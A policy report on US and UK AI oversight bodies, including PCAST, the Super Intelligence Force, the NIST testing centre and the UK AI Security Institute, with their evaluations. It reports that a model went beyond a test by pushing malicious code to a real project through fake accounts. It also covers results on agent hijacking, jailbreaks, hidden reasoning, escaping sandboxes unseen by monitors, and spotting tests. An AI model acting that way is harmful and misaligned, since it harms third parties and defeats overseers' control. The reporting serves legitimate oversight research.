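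Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told *Nature* that a council's membership usually reflects the president's priorities, and that the current PCAST was "about what you would expect". That is a fair explanation of the choices, but it doesn't make the council independent. PSAC also had industry members, but they served alongside academics, whereas people from the industry under study hold most of the seats on the current PCAST.

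Federal ethics law only partly addresses advisers' conflicts of interest. Outside members of a committee like PCAST usually serve as special government employees, a category for people who work for the government part-time or temporarily. A criminal statute forbids them to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or their employer's. The term covers decisions about one company or a clearly identifiable group of companies, such as the developers of frontier models, but not broad policy that affects many different interests. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers a general study of AI risk.

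Where the ban does apply, a federal regulation lets committee members discuss rules for their whole industry unless those rules would specially affect their own employer. The exemption covers their employment but not shares in the employer, and founders such as Zuckerberg, Huang and Ellison hold much of their wealth in such shares. They would have to stay out of the matter or obtain a written waiver, which an official can grant after certifying that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

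Members of such committees usually disclose their finances confidentially, so outsiders can see only the conflicts that are already public. Following these rules would not prove that a committee is independent either, as the dispute over the lead-poisoning panel showed.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

In a 2020 act, Congress had already created a broader source of outside advice, the National AI Advisory Committee, and directed it to advise the president on American competitiveness, the science of AI, the workforce and accountability.

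According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the members included James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as a trade union official, academics and the head of a non-profit research institute. The committee therefore had conflicts of interest too, but it also had members with reasons to challenge the companies. It published findings on AI safety and recommended that agencies publish summaries of their high-risk uses of AI.

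In January 2025 the committee drafted a report to the incoming administration, stressing its mandate from Congress and arguing that its duties matched the AI priorities of Trump's first term (NAIAC, 2025). The draft is the committee's last known work, and its status since then is unclear. The committee is a statutory body, but its charter may simply have lapsed. At the time, the administration was dismissing hundreds of outside science advisers, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026).

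### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses his preferred term for AI. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen's firm. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members.

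The task force's members are all federal officials, so it falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act and can meet in private. It is closer to a committee of ministers than to an advisory panel because its members run agencies that can act on its decisions. This gives it far more direct influence than PCAST has.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this began a 120-day period, ending on about 12 February 2027. By then the task force is supposed to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibilities.

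The US AI task force divided its work among three committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Michael's committee handles incident reporting and is designing a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. Kupor's committee covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement.

The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they had little new power to enforce this. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force relies instead on the White House Accord, a pledge company leaders made in September on security, independent testing and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding".

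Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that he expects Clayton to let the companies set up a body to regulate themselves. Clayton oversaw a similar body for stockbrokers when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks self-regulation could work, but warns that nobody will trust the six companies in the accord if they alone define safety and judge their own compliance. Three of the six (Google, Meta and Nvidia) also have a founder or chief executive on PCAST.

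The task force has to reconcile officials who disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael are wary of slowing development and of rules that would protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that rigid laws would soon be outdated, which is a reasonable worry. He added that everyone in the administration agreed on the need to win.

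In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office.

### The PCAST study of AI risk

At its first meeting, the task force agreed to commission a PCAST report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area presumably includes whether developers can keep their systems under control and who is responsible for the harm if they cannot.

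Clayton said the next day that Sacks would lead the study. That choice is the study's most obvious weakness, because Sacks had said the previous month that fear of AI was turning into a panic. A finding that the risks are modest will persuade few doubters if the study's leader already thought so, though a finding that some are serious would be unusually persuasive for the same reason. Sacks may be right, and choosing him is not equivalent to the energy secretary's choice of climate dissenters, because AI experts have no consensus for him to dissent from.

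The council also lacks specialists in some of the subjects it would assess. It has no biologist, as Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March, even though biosecurity is a third of the task. Its assessment of model control would cover Zuckerberg's and Brin's companies, among others.

Specialist help could fill some of these gaps. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, usually draft much of the text. If the institute's staff draft this study too, its quality may depend more on which outside experts they consult than on the 13 members. The Commerce Department has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Sacks's team can see the results, it could check the companies' claims against the government's evidence.

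Reuters reported no separate deadline for the study and no promise to publish it. To inform the task force's recommendations, PCAST would have to finish well before 12 February. That leaves less than four months for subjects that OTA would have studied for a year or more. The study is tied to a pending decision, an advantage OTA's reports often lacked. Wasinger and Yang (2026) treated the task force's work as still under way in an opinion article reposted on 3 December, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

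The Federal Advisory Committee Act gives the public some chance of seeing the result. A PCAST subcommittee can work in private, but the full council should then consider its report, normally in an open meeting like the one Biden's council held in 2024. The White House could close parts of that meeting, since a study of cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreleased models is likely to contain classified information and trade secrets.

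## The US government's AI testing centre

PCAST's study of AI risk will depend on AI companies' own accounts of their models unless someone in the government has tested the models. That is the job of a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The office can test models before public release, but only if the developer agrees.

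### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department founded the office in 2023, under Joe Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It survived the change of president, as MeriTalk notes, even though Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office. It was out of favour at first, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that it had no part in that winter's international AI summit in Paris. The article was right that the institute would be renamed, but gave the wrong new name.

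In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). A week earlier he had described the office as a place to have a model checked, and said "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

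The centre kept testing models, but its purpose changed. NIST (2025) announced that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Its mandate was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models. It also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

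An office with that last duty has a reason to judge American models leniently and look harder for faults in Chinese ones. The Agriculture Department had a similar conflict of interest over pesticides in the 1960s.

The office took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. Apart from the new term, the mandate on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the 2025 version.

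Neither renaming gave the centre a basis in statute. The Commerce Department created it and could presumably close it without asking Congress. The centre has lost some staff, but Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, led alignment work at OpenAI before joining the centre under Biden.

### Agreements, tests and money

The centre gets access to American models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024, giving NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The centre's staff test a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and give the developer their findings. The developer doesn't have to fix anything or delay the release.

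In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued that the government had no legal authority to make companies submit models for vetting, and that the centre's existing agreements offered a workable alternative. But these agreements are voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse the test. The first two agreements also did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

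Congress allocates the centre about $10 million a year. It had roughly $15 million to spend in 2026 because it was also drawing on a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OTA's last full budget was about twice the centre's annual allocation, without adjusting for three decades of inflation, and OTA did not have to compete with AI companies for staff or run any models. The centre's British counterpart has six to eight times as much money as it does, depending on whether one counts the loan.

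### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

The centre can test a model without its developer's agreement if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and alignment with Communist Party "talking points". On 30 September the centre published its first large study of this kind, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*.

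The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

In the centre's tests of ability, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The centre also found that one American model reached a similar level of performance to DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less on average, although DeepSeek was famous for being cheap.

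Another group of tests measured security. The tests for "agent hijacking" gave a model a user's task, such as handling email, and included instructions planted by an attacker in the material. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords in the simulation. The centre also tested a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With it, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

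The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the study a political attack presented as science. He pointed out that it had found no hidden backdoor or spyware in the models, and that running a downloaded model on a private computer sends no data to China. The centre had not claimed to find a backdoor, so his first point applies more to Lutnick's conclusion than to the tests. The results on jailbreaks and hijacking are serious for anyone who builds a product on these models, wherever the models run.

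The choice of questions is easier to criticise, because the centre ran the test of Chinese political bias that the Action Plan had called for but no matching test for American political bias. The twelvefold difference in hijacking is also only a ratio. It could describe a gap between two low rates or between a low one and a high one, so on its own it would be little help to a company deciding whether it could use the model safely. The jailbreak result is more informative because it gives both rates.

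The centre evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in the spring of 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, later cited both studies as examples of the centre's value, saying they helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Because these findings suited the government, they are a weak test of the centre's independence. Its reports on American companies' models would be a stronger test, but the administration stopped them in June 2026.

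### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to run the centre. The White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

Burns's background raised a question about conflicts of interest, since the centre tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. But the administration had appointed him knowing where he had worked, and a month earlier Trump had put the leaders of Google, Meta and Nvidia on PCAST. The episode seems to reflect a dispute about one company more than a rule about industry ties. It also showed that the centre's director had no protection against the White House, even though the post was in the Commerce Department.

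Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives no political motive for his departure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head in addition to his own job. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

### The June order on early access

On 2 June 2026, a few weeks after Burns's removal, Trump signed an executive order on access to new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

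The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would also help choose those partners.

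An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order does not mention the testing centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. That requirement was a late addition to the draft. The NSA's director must also consult a list of officials about which models to cover, but the list includes no one from the Commerce Department.

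The NSA is well suited to this job because it knows how real attackers work and can compare a model's abilities with secret information about the defences of American networks, whereas the centre's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. But the order defines dangerous models by their cyber abilities alone, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify as dangerous, although the centre does test for that ability. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order provided no new money and that the scheme would miss any developer who declined to take part.

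Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the companies agreed to or what role the centre has. Transformer had reported in July that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the new standards, which would be considerably larger than its role in the order.

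### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The administration soon made an urgent decision about Anthropic in which the centre's tests counted for little. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. On 12 June, before the new framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models.

The department did this with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) says that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump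 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July.

The testing centre belongs to the same department that sent the letter. It had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall had been briefed on the model's technical abilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the decision. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

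Slowness, the usual complaint about OTA, does not explain why officials made so little use of the centre's results, which were ready in time. The centre's tests could have helped show whether Anthropic's safeguards were easier to get around than those of its competitors. If they were not, there was little technical reason to single out Anthropic. Nobody has published what the centre found on this point, so the tests may also have supported the decision without officials acknowledging it.

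Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit access to its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer the model only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The centre again had only a marginal role in the decision. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval, PYMNTS reported. His criticism may be partisan, but Axios' *AI+ Government* also described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without written rules.

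The centre had experts, but as with OTA before it, no step in the process required officials to hear from them.

### The halt in published reports

In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

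A short pause was defensible because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers, and the government was about to move some of this testing into a classified system. But officials could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest. The pause was also still in place in November, after the 60 days that the order allowed for setting up the new system had passed.

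The halt was only partial. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the reported order. In July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

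The centre also kept publishing guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's controls. Two of them are to notify the government and to share information publicly. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

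The public can therefore still read the centre's advice to companies and some of its findings about Chinese models, but not its findings about the American models that most Americans use. This selective publication hurts the centre's technical credibility even if every published result is correct, because readers cannot tell whether an American model would have done as badly on the same test.

OpenAI's published account of its safety testing of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. The centre may have found some that it reported only in private, so this is better evidence of its low public profile than of the quality of its work.

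### Questions from Congress

On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to the national cyber director and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing tests would make the US more competitive, because it helps American researchers and companies and exposes the faults of Chinese models. Budd is a Republican, so his letter was some evidence that the centre had support in both parties.

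Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, sent a sharper letter on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removal of the centre's leaders, the deletion of the web page and the block on reports. He also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, which Trump's Action Plan had told the centre to study.

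The letter is careless about Fall's departure, saying first that he resigned and later that he was among the leaders whom the White House had reportedly "ousted". Its complaint about the missing censorship results is stronger, because it relies on the administration's own instructions. The complaint also shows that the halt was not simply a way to protect American companies, since those results would have embarrassed Chinese ones.

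### The informal link to the White House

In the autumn, the administration asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press learned this from two former government officials, who did not want to be named because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House has altered a finding, but a change would be hard to detect because an informal arrangement leaves few records and the centre no longer publishes the reports that might reveal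 it.

Others think that a link to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this view some support, because the centre's position in the Commerce Department left it far from the people who decided what to do about Anthropic. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials may now also make such decisions.

The department had already given the centre little independence. The White House had removed Burns and officials had stopped the reports months before anyone asked the staff to report to the White House. The new link may therefore reduce the centre's freedom less than critics fear. But this access is useful to the public only if the centre can also say openly what it found. PSAC's members had access but could not speak openly, and officials misrepresented their advice.

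### Bills to put the centre into law

Congress has considered establishing the centre in law since at least September 2024, when the House science committee approved a bill to do so (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). The leading current bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, which the same committee approved by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no later step. A Senate bill, described in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would also create the centre by law.

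Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), deals with several of the problems of 2026. It would let the centre's director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". It would also give the director a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, replacing the informal link with an open one.

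Other parts of the bill are weaker. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the White House could still remove someone like Burns after four days. A director who can lose the job at any time may hesitate to publish an unwelcome report. Testing would remain voluntary. The centre would need a company's consent to release information the company had given it, and no government body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These limits make companies more willing to share their models, but they also give a developer some control over what the public learns about its product.

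The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 experts hired outside normal civil service rules. According to Transformer, a House rule on spending had kept the figure at $20 million. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

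Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire independent auditors certified by the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override many state laws on AI, a step most Democrats oppose. By July, it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, according to Transformer.

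## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has kept publishing critical findings about American companies' models since its counterpart, the American testing centre, paused its own reports on them in June 2026. The institute has far more money than the American centre, but no more legal power to make a company cooperate.

### From task force to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up a task force on advanced AI inside its science and technology department, with £100 million to spend and the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. That November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the task force became the AI Safety Institute.

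The institute hired quickly. Its progress reports show that between October 2023 and February 2024 it took on 23 researchers, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government at salaries below what private firms pay.

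In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work narrowed less than this suggested. The institute did more work on crime, but it also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and how much AI speeds up office work. It continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

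### Money, legal status and access

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could close or merge it without legislation. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research.

The institute had roughly $80 million to $90 million a year in mid-2026, judging by Transformer's comparison with the American centre. In October the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That money will presumably be spread over several years.

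Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. It has working arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 leading systems over two years. Some of this access goes well beyond what a customer gets. The institute has tested models with their safeguards switched off, which shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. By July 2026 it was also testing the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents.

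The weakness of these arrangements became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies".

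Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations without giving it to the institute. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing.

The administration soon changed its mind, as the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, and a company can release a model in less time than that. The institute therefore needs the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies.

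### Who decides what the institute publishes

The institute has no statutory right to publish, so ministers presumably make the final decisions about its reports. It is less clear whether a company can delay a finding or remove part of one.

Companies do not seem able to block all criticism. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, the institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute also publishes embarrassing findings about itself. In April 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent confined to its research platform had worked out which organisation was running the test and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

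But the institute seems to make some concessions. Its December 2026 report includes results for a model code-named DERWENT without identifying the developer. The institute may have had to agree to anonymity to test an unreleased model. The public can still learn about a trend from the results, but customers cannot tell which company's product has the problem.

Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence another evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He did not say that Anthropic had done this to the institute, but the institute also depends on Anthropic for access.

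### Jailbreaks that take longer to find

The 2025 trends report measured how long the institute's specialists needed to find a jailbreak that worked generally. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this one of the "huge strides" in AI safeguards.

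According to the same announcement, the testers could get past every system's safeguards in some way, and protection varied between companies. The longer time probably deters casual misuse, but several hours is only a small obstacle to a determined, skilled attacker.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions outside a hacking exercise set by the institute, affecting real people and organisations. The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then usual in these tests, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 per cent).

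AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm but called the incident serious. It disclosed the incident on 4 August and stopped its riskiest cyber tests.

AISI had left a dangerous model connected to the internet. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it said it could resume most testing after about two months. By then it had tightened its control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. A testing laboratory can itself endanger the public, a problem that a committee would never face if it only read other people's reports.

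The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. If the second is right, good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. The public disagreement is some evidence of the institute's independence, since it relies on Anthropic for future models.

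### The December 2026 report on monitoring

Companies increasingly use AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A common safeguard is a second AI system that reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and flags anything that looks wrong. In May 2026 the institute predicted that this monitoring would become harder as models improved. It then tracked the relevant abilities in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

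AISI published the public summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), on 2 December. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main numbers.

A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model doesn't write down, so one experiment measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with up to about 6 minutes for earlier models.

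Another experiment tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running software, without setting off an automated monitor. In the version with the weakest protections, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. DERWENT succeeded in 32 per cent.

The 45 per cent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64 per cent of the total, so the model succeeded in roughly 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The institute was also testing a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the most elaborate attempts. The results therefore show what the model could do under favourable conditions, not how often a released model would behave this way. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will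 reverse by itself.

### Evidence of influence

The institute has probably had the most effect on companies' safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that companies use the findings to strengthen their protections. Developers' own safety documents also list weaknesses that the institute found. This is decent evidence that companies pay attention, though a company may fix only the problems that are cheap to fix. There is no clear public case of a company delaying a release because of the institute's work.

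Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. The institute has also supported an international scientific report on AI safety.

The best evidence of influence on policy dates from November 2026. On 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They stressed their uncertainty but warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

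Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the institute publish it that afternoon. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four international guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham wants G20 countries to agree to the guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027.

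He told the committee that his intervention came partly from the institute and partly from conversations with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of whose staff thought governments needed to act. Byrne pointed out that a parliamentary report two weeks earlier had set out many of the same principles. The institute was therefore one of several causes of the change, and the guardrails are not yet law.

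Burnham published the letter quickly, whereas Nixon kept the Garwin report secret because he had rejected its advice. The letter helped Burnham make the case for putting AI at the top of the G20 agenda, which he had promised in September to do. A letter criticising one of his own AI projects would be a better test of whether he publishes unwelcome advice.

### Closeness to ministers and companies

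The ministers who pay for the institute also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she left those posts for personal reasons, the AI minister thanked her for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises a newer government task force on AI.

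The October funding package shows the same mixture of aims. Besides money for the institute, it included a separate biological security laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. None of the credits go to the institute, but they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose products the institute tests.

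The government presents the institute's closeness to ministers as a strength, and Burnham's use of the letter supports that view. The American centre had lost influence in June because of its distance from the White House. The institute's critical reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are also evidence against the claim that ministers have silenced it. The danger is more likely to be in decisions that outsiders never see, such as which model to test next or how soon to publish.

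Staff moves between the institute and AI companies raise a similar problem. The institute recruited some of its first leaders from Google DeepMind, and the companies can pay its researchers more. A tester who hopes to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it. Cooling-off periods and public disclosure of financial interests would be more practical than a ban on such moves.

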